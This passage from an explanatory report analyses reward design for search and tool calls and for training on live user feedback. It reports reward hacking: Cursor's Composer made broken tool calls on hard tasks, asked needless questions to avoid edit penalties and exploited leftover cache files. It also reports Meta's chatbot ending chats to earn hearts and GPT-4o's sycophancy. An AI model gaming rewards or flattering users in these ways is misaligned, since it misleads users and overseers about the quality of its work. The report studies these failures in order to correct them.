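where σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches across attempts at the question, and η is a cap. If four right answers used 1, 1, 2 and 2 searches, σ² is 0.25, so the first two earn 1.5 and the other two earn 1. If all four used two searches, σ is 0 and there is no bonus. The idea is that when the number of searches varies a lot among attempts, some of those searches were probably unnecessary.

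A penalty for searching is no milder when it is framed as a bonus for searching less. Suppose half of the attempts at a question search once, the other half don't search, and the cap on the bonus is at least 0.5. A right answer is then worth 1.5 without a search and 1 with one, which is equivalent to discounting right answers that used a search by a third. A model with p₀ = 0.55 and p₁ = 0.80 would earn 0.825 by answering directly and 0.80 by searching, so the reward would favour answering directly even though searching is 25 percentage points more accurate.

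In practice the model didn't start avoiding searches it needed. On four sets of multi-step questions, it averaged 1.61 searches per question, and a model judge marked 55.2% of its answers correct. The original R1-Searcher averaged 2.30 searches and got 52.9% correct. Asked who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded, the model searched for the year, 1812, but relied on memory for the president, James Madison.

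The bonus caused only part of this reduction. On the two sets where Song and colleagues compared versions trained with and without it, the bonus lowered the number of searches from 1.91 to 1.74 and from 2.37 to 2.06, about half of the difference from R1-Searcher. The new model was also first trained to imitate examples that mixed recall with searching. During reinforcement learning, it also trained on its own right answers, rewritten to use the retrieved facts without a search. The model searched rarely after the imitation stage, then searched more for most of the remaining training as it learned that searching led to more right answers, so the bonus was not strong enough to prevent that learning.

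### When making no calls earns full marks

*S1-VL*, the model for scientific images that stopped calling tools altogether, shows how a modest efficiency reward can go wrong. The model can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image before it answers. ScienceOne AI, its developer, first used the reward

R = 0.5 · answer + 0.3 · consistency + 0.2 · efficiency

The efficiency score was perfect for zero or one tool calls and fell from the second call onwards. It was meant to discourage repeated cropping, but in training the model learned never to use the tool.

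The efficiency score can't fully explain this, because one call scored as well as none. The consistency score was probably the deciding factor. For an answer without a tool, a judge checked only whether the reasoning supported the answer. If the model had cropped the image, a judge also checked whether the crop contained the information needed, and the consistency score was the average of the two. This made using the tool riskier early in training, when many crops are poor. A right answer with sound reasoning would score 1.00 with no call, but 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85 with one useless crop. The reward offset that risk only when a crop changed a wrong answer into a right one.

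ScienceOne AI then changed two things. Zero calls now earned an efficiency score of 0, while one call still earned 1, with a gradual decline to 0 at eight calls. A separate bonus rewarded any attempt with at least one call. The new reward was

R = 0.5 · answer + 0.3 · consistency + 0.1 · efficiency + 0.1 · bonus

This stopped the collapse by introducing an event reward. A right answer with no call now earns at most 0.80. With one useless crop it earns 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.85, and with eight calls and full consistency it earns 0.90. The model therefore always earns more by calling the tool, even when the crop is useless, although an efficiency reward is meant to discourage unnecessary calls.

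The revised reward is less harmful than it would be in a general assistant, because ScienceOne AI had already filtered the training examples. If an example's image operations didn't contribute to the solution, the company removed them and kept the example as text-only reasoning. A version of the model trained by imitation without this step called the tool unnecessarily, and its score on a set of galaxy images fell from 42.45% to 34.73%. As in *MMSearch-R1*, much of the judgement about when to use a tool seems to come from the choice of examples.

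A cleaner fix would have kept the efficiency scores for zero calls and one call equal, and stopped the crop check from lowering the score of a correct answer. ScienceOne AI doesn't appear to have tried this. It might not have been enough by itself, since a model that has entirely stopped calling a tool needs some incentive to start again.

### Why an early charge stops exploration

A model has to practise searching before searching helps much. Suppose that at the start of training a search raises the chance of a right answer only from 0.30 to 0.32, but with practice would raise it to 0.60. If right answers earn the same reward with or without a search, training slightly favours searching, so the model practises and the advantage grows. If searching reduces the reward for a right answer by 10%, the expected reward from searching starts at 0.288, below the 0.30 from answering directly. Training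 then makes searches rarer, so the model gets less practice and never reaches the 0.60 success rate, at which searching would earn 0.54 even after the reduction.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of OTC-PO in *Learning When Not to Act*, and object to hard limits on tool calls for a similar reason. If the software cuts off an attempt that was about to succeed, the attempt scores the same as one that would have failed, so the model can't learn that its approach was working.

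Their method, EAPO, makes the charge depend on how well the model is doing. If d is the share of attempts at a question that are wrong, a right answer with m calls has its reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d) · exp(−(m − k))

where k is the fewest calls in any right answer in the group. With 16 attempts of which only 2 are right, d is 0.875, and a right answer with one call more than necessary keeps 92% of its reward. With 14 right, d is 0.125 and the same answer keeps only 45%. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, the charge is therefore very small. Chen, Tang and colleagues found that stronger and weaker versions of the charge gave similar results for roughly the first 25 steps, as this formula would lead one to expect.

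(The formula has an odd side effect. An attempt in the wrong format starts at −1 and goes through the same multiplication, so on an easy question an extra call makes the punishment for bad formatting smaller.)

EAPO also deals with the opposite problem, where a model searches every time and so produces no evidence of what it could have answered without searching. In each group of 16 attempts, the software forbids tools in at least two. If those attempts are right, they are direct evidence that the tool was unnecessary.

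On four sets of multi-step questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with EAPO averaged an F1 score of 51.6% with 2.08 calls per question, compared with 46.8% and 2.87 calls for GRPO. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from an unrelated change that gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure about. The effect of the charge is clearer when the full method is compared with a version without it. On HotpotQA, the full method made 1.99 calls and scored 54.1%, while the version without the charge made 3.49 calls and scored 51.2%.

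EAPO did much less to reduce tool calls on simple problems, where one would most want a reduction. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the untrained model answered 90.2% correctly with no tools. After EAPO it answered 92.0% correctly but still averaged 1.01 code calls per problem, though it could already solve most of them without tools. Zeng and colleagues' flat penalty per call brought their model down to 0.3 calls per problem on the same test. EAPO may have done less because it gets its attempts without tools by telling the model not to use any, so the model may have learned to answer directly only when told to.

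### A charge above a budget

A budget is another way to leave room for exploration. *Synthesize and Reward*, whose penalty applies only above a limit, subtracts

α · max(0, m − B) / B, where B = g + ⌈g/2⌉

Here g is the number of calls the task needs, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the brackets mean rounding up. Nine calls on a task that needs four would therefore incur a penalty of α/2. The formula allows some slack because a model working with a live system often has to look something up before it can act, for example by listing a customer's orders before cancelling one. A flat penalty on every call beyond the fourth would discourage these lookups.

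The budget guards against tool avoidance because it never rewards going below the limit. But it requires knowing g, which here comes from the recorded solution to each synthetic task. For ordinary questions, a designer could estimate g from the model's own correct answers, as OTC-PO does with n, though using the typical number of calls would be safer than using the lowest.

### Showing the model what it could have done

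AKBE does not change the reward. During training, Chen, Zong and colleagues have the model attempt each question 16 times with the search engine and 8 times without it. They then choose one attempt for the model to imitate, based on which kind produced a right answer.

| With search | Without search | What the model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right | None right | The right attempt with the fewest searches |
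| At least one right | At least one right | A right attempt without search |
| None right | At least one right | A right attempt without search |
| None right | None right | Nothing |

The model still trains on right answers with GRPO, and the imitation is added with a small weight of 0.05. In one example, the model had to name the investor whom the Baupost Group asked to run its hedge fund. It wrongly guessed Warren Buffett without searching but found Seth Klarman with one search, so it imitated the attempt that used search.

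On the multi-step questions, AKBE was more accurate than Search-R1 (46.82% against 45.40%) and used fewer searches (2.60 against 3.16). The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43.19% to 45.24%, while its searches fell from 3.77 to 2.94. Training was also 15% faster per step on average, despite the additional attempts, because attempts without search are quick and the others became shorter.

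The first row of the table keeps the model from avoiding searches. When Chen, Zong and colleagues left it out, accuracy fell to 43.56%, below that of ordinary training, and the model averaged 2.15 searches. All the remaining examples showed it answering from memory. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the weight on imitation rose above 0.2. In another variant, the model also learned to avoid a rejected attempt for each question, usually one with many searches. It did well at first but collapsed after step 150. Chen, Zong and colleagues think good and bad attempts had so much in common that training against the bad ones suppressed searching in general.

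The timing of the comparison matters too. When the examples came from a model that had already finished training, the new model searched less but was about a point less accurate. The finished model could answer some questions from memory that the new one couldn't yet, so its examples trained the new model to skip searches it still needed. The same danger exists with *ToolVision*, where an estimate made before training can go out of date.

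AKBE's main weakness is that it counts a question as answerable without search if the model gets just one of eight attempts right from memory. If the model is right one time in eight from memory and nine times in ten with a search, AKBE still trains it to imitate the attempt from memory, although p₁ − p₀ is nearly 0.8. About 17% or 18% of the questions in this category had exactly one right attempt out of eight. The small weight limits the damage, but AKBE already samples 16 attempts with search and 8 without, so it could easily compare the two success rates instead, as the rule for when to search requires.

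It's also unclear how much of the reduction in searches requires a special method. Chen, Zong and colleagues found that a model trained with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that filters out questions with uniform results, made only 2.61 searches per question without any charge or imitation. This was almost exactly the number made with GRPO plus AKBE. Adding AKBE to DAPO lowered the number to 2.38 and improved accuracy by 0.36 points.

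Paired attempts of this kind are the most promising place to start for a designer whose model searches too much, because they give a reason to discourage a particular search on a particular question. If a penalty for tool calls is necessary, it should apply only when the answer is right, stay close to zero until the model has learned to use the tool, and exempt questions the model can't answer without help.

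### Small models and short answers

Apart from *S1-VL*, which has 32 billion parameters, the models trained with the methods above have only 1.5 to 8 billion, so it isn't clear how the results carry over to larger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on tools more, since their 7-billion-parameter model made 3.28 searches on Natural Questions under PPO and their 3-billion-parameter model made 1.74. But the difference was much smaller under GRPO, where the two made 1.70 and 1.43. The 32-billion-parameter model that Zeng and colleagues trained responded well to a penalty, but it was running code, not searching.

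Most of the tests also use questions with short factual answers, along with some competition mathematics. Chen, Tang and colleagues point out that existing tests concentrate on hard problems, and that measuring unnecessary tool use would require questions ranging from easy to hard. The tests also count a search as waste if it only confirms an answer the model already had right. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may want the assistant to check even when it is fairly sure, and may want a source to read, but none of the charges in this section gives the model credit for either.

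## Learning from what users do in a live product

The training methods described so far score a model against reference answers, lists of correct calls or a judge's verdicts. None of these shows whether a user welcomed an extra check or found it annoying. A company with a live product can also observe what people do with the model's work and turn that into a reward.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has an agent called Composer that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. In March 2026, Cursor published *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), an unusually detailed account of how it trains Composer on users' reactions. The paper also describes two ways the model learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

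### A new version every five hours

Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests the new version to see whether it has got worse, and ships it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day. The speed helps because users' reactions are most informative about the version they used.

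Cursor trains on real users because users are the hardest part of the job to simulate. A company can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but a simulated programmer introduces errors. Models can also exploit a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

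The reward is much noisier in live training than in simulation because a user makes a request once and sees one response. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A bad attempt in a live product also wastes a real person's time. Cassano therefore sees live training as a way to improve a model that is already good. People won't use a bad model, so they won't give feedback on it.

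(In its simulated training, Cursor does compare groups of attempts. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that it leaves out the division by the spread, to stop small differences in behaviour from counting for too much.)

Cursor reported three results from A/B testing live training on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures the first two in its A/B tests. It checks what fraction of the agent's changes remain after fixed intervals, and has a language model judge from users' replies whether they are satisfied. A user is probably satisfied if they move on to the next feature, and probably not if they paste in an error report.

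In an earlier Cursor test, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, a tool that searches code by meaning raised code retention by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files, and removing it raised follow-ups expressing dissatisfaction by 2.2%. Live training thus seems to have helped about as much as adding a useful search tool, a respectable but not transformative gain.

### How a broken tool call avoided punishment

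Composer sometimes makes an invalid tool call, and Cursor originally discarded those examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it never received a negative reward for doing so.

It may seem odd that a model can learn a behaviour from examples that its training left out. Suppose Composer can either make a valid attempt at a task, which earns +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, or make a broken call. If valid attempts usually fail, training makes them less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the broken call becomes more likely, even though no reward ever reinforced it. In this example, discarding the broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. A valid attempt that succeeds with probability s has an expected reward of

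s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

which is below 0 whenever s is less than 0.5. On easier tasks the valid attempt still earns more, so the model would break its calls only where it expects to do badly. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this mechanism doesn't require any intention to cheat.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. To remove the incentive entirely, the penalty for a broken call has to be at least as large as the penalty for a failed attempt. If it were only 0.5 in the example above, a valid attempt would be the better choice only when 2s − 1 > −0.5, or s > 0.25, so the model would still gain by breaking its calls on the hardest tasks.

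A designer also has to know what caused an error. Heule and Katz distinguish the model's own mistakes, such as invalid arguments, from failures at an outside provider of web search or image generation. They use this distinction to monitor faults, but it would matter just as much in a reward, because a model that lost reward every time a search provider went down might learn to stop searching.

Penalizing a whole attempt for one bad call works poorly when the attempt is long. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore added a correction at the point of the mistake. It inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's new probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to match the new probabilities without the hint.

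### Asking a question instead of editing

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. It learned to do this more and more. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask questions from ever reversing, though they don't describe the quirk. Under a sound reward function, a needless question should at some point score lower than a risky edit.

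Cursor noticed the problem because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Without a correction, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. The company changed the reward until the rate stabilized.

This is a harder problem than the broken calls, because a question is sometimes the best response, while a broken call never helps. If a user asks Composer to "clean up the login code", it may be wise to check what they mean before changing twenty files. Cursor also tests for the opposite fault of editing code when the user only asked a question about it. A flat penalty on the model's questions would encourage that fault. The value of a question, like that of a search, depends on what the model would have got wrong without it.

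The habit could also make the A/B results look better than they should. Suppose users make 60 safe requests and 40 risky ones, and keep 90% of the safe edits and 50% of the risky ones. If the model always edits, users keep 54 + 20 = 74 of its 100 edits. If it instead asks a question on every risky request, they keep 54 of 60. The share of edits kept rises from 74% to 90%, but users initially get 20 fewer useful edits. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran the A/B test before or after fixing this problem, so the 2.28% figure would be more informative alongside the editing rate.

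The fall in dissatisfied messages is better evidence, since people who keep getting needless questions tend to complain. But if Cursor also uses this measure of users' replies in the reward, the test partly measures what the model was trained to produce, as happened with the user ratings for GPT-4o. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal for Composer 2.

### What silence is worth

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, deals with inaction more openly. Tab predicts a programmer's next change as they type, and they press the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates its reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

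0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only if it has a better than 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the suggestion's length and of jumps to other places in the code.

The 0 for silence affects the decision as much as the other two numbers do. The table shows what happens if a designer changes it or discards the rejected suggestions, as Cursor discarded Composer's broken calls.

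| Reward for showing nothing | Reward for a rejected suggestion | Show a suggestion when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | p > 25% |
| −0.10 | −0.25 | p > 15% |
| +0.10 | −0.25 | p > 35% |
| 0 | Discarded, so effectively 0 | p > 0% |

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the suggestions the model dropped were mostly ones they would have rejected. Cursor achieved this clear improvement by rewarding an event, a key press. It helped that the reward also penalized rejected suggestions and that accepting a suggestion takes very little effort.

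Developers also have to decide how to interpret a lack of response from the user. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spent 11 seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepted it, this would apparently still be recorded as a rejection. Training on that record would favour suggestions that people can read quickly.

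Users of coding agents usually don't comment on the quality of the work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) had a model label users' reactions in 125,528 coding sessions. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually move on to their next request. Cursor's test treats moving on as a strong sign of success, whereas the Qwen labels lean towards neutral when a reaction is ambiguous. Two companies could therefore train on the same conversations and reward different behaviour.

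Missing data can also affect training in simulation. Some designers discard attempts that run past the length limit because an unfinished attempt is hard to score. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one group that found this made outputs grow too quickly, which is expected if running too long no longer counts as a failure. Others found that discarding these attempts improved answers on shorter tasks. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding them in small trials and kept them in.

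### How other companies score coding help

GitHub has had similar trouble with its coding assistant, Copilot. It originally optimized completions for the highest acceptance rate. As GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains, the company realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. It added other measures, including how many suggested characters users accept and keep.

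An early version that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning then overcorrected, writing completions that were too long and padded with comments. Rewarding retained characters could cause this, since a comment is unlikely to break anything and people may not bother to delete it. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward was responsible. It added a penalty for unnecessary comments, and the finished model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters accepted and kept.

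GitHub's feature for predicting a programmer's next edit shows why acceptance rates should be read alongside how often suggestions are shown. For its November release, GitHub reported a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, but the model showed suggestions 24.5% less often. If the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept, they accepted about 4% fewer suggestions overall. The rate at which people hid suggestions also fell by 25.6%, so many users were probably happier with the new model. Some programmers had asked GitHub for fewer suggestions and others for more, so no single threshold for showing them can suit both groups.

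The acceptance rate can also change for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that adding a fixed delay before suggestions appeared raised acceptance from 4.89% to 15.43%. A delay that adapted to the user's behaviour raised it further, to 18.60%. These were successive phases of one deployment, so other things may have changed, but a threefold rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Cursor found that acceptance also depends on the user, with junior developers more likely to accept code from Tab and senior developers more likely to accept code from agents. A model trained on acceptance could therefore increase its reward by learning when and for whom to make suggestions, without writing better code.

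Tencent trains a coding model on the code that users end up with, rather than on whether they accepted a suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion, then waits until the programmer leaves that spot. Another model trims the code that is now between those two parts to a suitable length, and the coding model learns to imitate the result. If the user rejected the suggestion and wrote something better, the model learns from the user's version. Over five months, the acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

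Often the right suggestion is nothing, so Echo's training data also includes empty examples. When Dong and colleagues used too many of them, the model rarely made suggestions. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. Setting this ratio explicitly is much safer than letting it depend on what the data pipeline happens to discard, though finding the right one still takes trial and error.

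Discarding bad examples can do harm even when no model is exploiting the gap. A model that the Qwen Team trained to imitate the responses in its coding sessions averaged 41.8% on three tests of software repair. The score fell to 37.2% when the team left out responses that users had reacted badly to. The team suggests the rejected responses still contained useful material. A method that kept those responses and trained the model away from them beat plain imitation on all five benchmarks, with 59.8% against 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Cursor's repair for the broken calls also kept the bad examples and trained the model away from them.

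### Whether real users catch a model that cheats

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. They write that a model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

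The argument depends on that last condition, but a reward that fully captured what users want could not be hacked, so the condition assumes the problem is already solved. The question is whether users' displeasure corrects a reward that is wrong, and Cursor's own two cases suggest that it may not. Users who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance never affected the reward. With the needless questions, Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through separate monitoring, and its engineers had to change the reward.

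Monitoring of this kind also works in simulation. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor used monitoring tools to catch the model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Live users therefore offer less of an advantage than Jackson and colleagues suggest.

Learning from what users do is still an advantage because most programmers run their code, and it's difficult to get someone to keep an edit that crashes the program. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that live tests catch cases where the work looks right to an automated grader but feels worse to a developer. Cursor checks whether several measures move together instead of trusting one, which makes a hack like asking needless questions easier to spot.

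However, users' feedback can only reflect problems they notice. When Cursor described its system, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that someone discovered a month later would have counted as a success. Dong and colleagues also worry that the code people keep may be a quick workaround they meant to replace. The Qwen Team call users the most faithful judges of an agent's work, but they also regard reward hacking as inevitable when a model is trained for long enough against any imperfect measure.

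Cursor's argument is strongest for work that users can check. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether the code runs, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a job or a marriage may never learn whether the advice was good. Users may also reward the wrong thing, as they probably did when GPT-4o flattered them. A company that rewards a chatbot for emoji reactions would have even less reason than Cursor to expect users to show when a model pleases them without helping them.

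## How training on engagement strengthens these effects

Chatbot users can seldom check an answer, so companies that want to learn from users often settle for signs that the answer pleased them. An engagement signal is a user action, such as clicking, reacting, sending another message or returning the next day, that a company treats as a measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an unusually full account of training on such a signal, describes how Meta rewarded its chatbot for replies that people were likely to mark with a heart.

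### A reward for hearts

Meta AI users heart about one reply in a thousand, which they do by pressing and holding the reply. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more strongly linked to users returning. When new users' share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings.

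The link between hearts and users returning is weaker than it looks, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. The largest increase Han and colleagues achieved was 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would raise the odds of their returning by only about 0.02%. A heart may well show that a user is content, but that doesn't mean a chatbot can retain users by collecting more hearts. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from their live test.

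Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share of hearted replies to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well may stop doing so once a model is optimized for it.

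The main experiment compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest reward. The reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, which differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

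| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The smaller rise is much less certain than the larger one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the true uncertainty is wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although many came from the same people.

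Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much because the score has no natural zero. Scores of this kind are based on a formula that converts the difference between two replies' scores into the chance that a rater prefers one of them. If the published figures are on that scale, a drop of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but modest difference. Some of the drop may also have come from giving helpfulness less weight in training, regardless of what the other goal was. Training a version with the same weight on a neutral goal would have shown whether it did.

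Safety got slightly worse in both versions, by about the same amount. With the smaller weight, the model also refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have become less likely to refuse requests of any kind. That would fit the fact that the reward model tended to score refusals low even when refusing was right, since people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples and saw only marginal improvement.

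### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the larger weight overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and ended conversations that had hardly begun. In one sample, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

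Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. They became about 2 percentage points more common and have double the usual rate of hearts, which accounts for roughly 2 of the 28 points. Most of the rest presumably came from the model's more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, as the length of its replies barely changed.

The reward model treated farewells as good answers, but its prediction about hearts was right. Its average score rose by 33% for the version with the larger weight, and live hearts rose by 28%; the difference between the two is within the margin of error. People give hearts for reasons other than the quality of the help, so a more accurate predictor of hearts would have the same fault. Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

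Using a separate set of prompts for each reward made the problem worse, because when a reply earned a reward for hearts, nothing checked whether it was also helpful. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would still allow a goodbye where the user expects one. This is the most promising of their proposals, though they haven't tested it.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Engagement training therefore doesn't always make a chatbot try to prolong the conversation, and whether it does depends on the signal used.

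Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a Chai user would send another message. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies and showed the one with the highest score. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, without changing the chatbot's own parameters.

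Chai's labels always mark the last reply in a conversation as a failure. That is defensible for an entertainment app. With an assistant, the last reply is often the one that solved the user's problem, so a reward of this kind would penalize the assistant for solving it.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

An engagement signal can affect a chatbot far more than users' original preference would suggest, because the effect accumulates over several steps. The evidence is good for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

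| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Few users give the signal, mostly in certain kinds of conversation | Meta measured this |
| The reward model learns tone and farewells along with quality | Meta measured this |
| Training makes those features more common | Meta measured this in a live test |
| The company chooses releases by a related signal | OpenAI and its employees describe a case, but nobody has published the size of the effect |
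| Users who like the result supply more of the next round's data | Inference, with some support from simulations |

Users of Meta's chatbot tend to give hearts in conversations where they bond with it, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. Among the ten most common uses, hearts rose most after training in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People who ask for help with a spreadsheet almost never give hearts, but they get the same cheerful model as everyone else. People also hold back feedback because giving it is hard. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers, including that users often can't verify what the chatbot has told them.

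Training then exaggerates whatever the signal favours. In Meta's data, "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, but training with the larger weight made "bye" nearly four times as common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training on people's preferences through a reward model. In an idealized version of it, training turns the original policy π₀ into

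π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is its reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards higher rewards. If every flattering reply scores Δ more than every honest one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(βΔ).

A model that flatters the user in 20% of its replies has odds of flattery of 0.25. If βΔ is 1, the odds rise to 0.68 and the model flatters in 40% of its replies. Doubling the pressure while the users' preference stays the same raises βΔ to 2, and the model then flatters in 65% of its replies. A model that never flatters stays at zero, because the training multiplies its existing odds, which are zero.

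The same formula predicts that flattery will decrease when the reward model scores honest replies higher than flattering ones. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so corrections scored higher more often than not. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the formula predicts.

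These reward models did not learn from engagement in a product. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings would be more biased if people rated answers to their own prompts, since they are likely to share the mistakes in those prompts. Ordinary users who give feedback are nearly always rating answers to their own prompts. The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it.

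Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of exactly Δ would keep flattery at 20% without changing the rest of the training. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can endorse a belief just by choosing which facts to mention.

### When flattery wins the launch test

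OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days, shows how a launch decision can add to the effect of training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In a fuller account three days later, OpenAI said that its launch checks had included no test for sycophancy, that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, and that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show it in enough detail.

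Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes how engineers made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

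OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said that it felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its hands-on testing.

OpenAI first proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. If that means retention, the change could have made the decision worse, because the same model also did better on daily return, which is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or troubled people use it more, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that it helps them.

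Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version the company restored. An A/B test compares a candidate with the current version, so if each release flatters a little more than the one before, every comparison can look acceptable while the total change becomes large.

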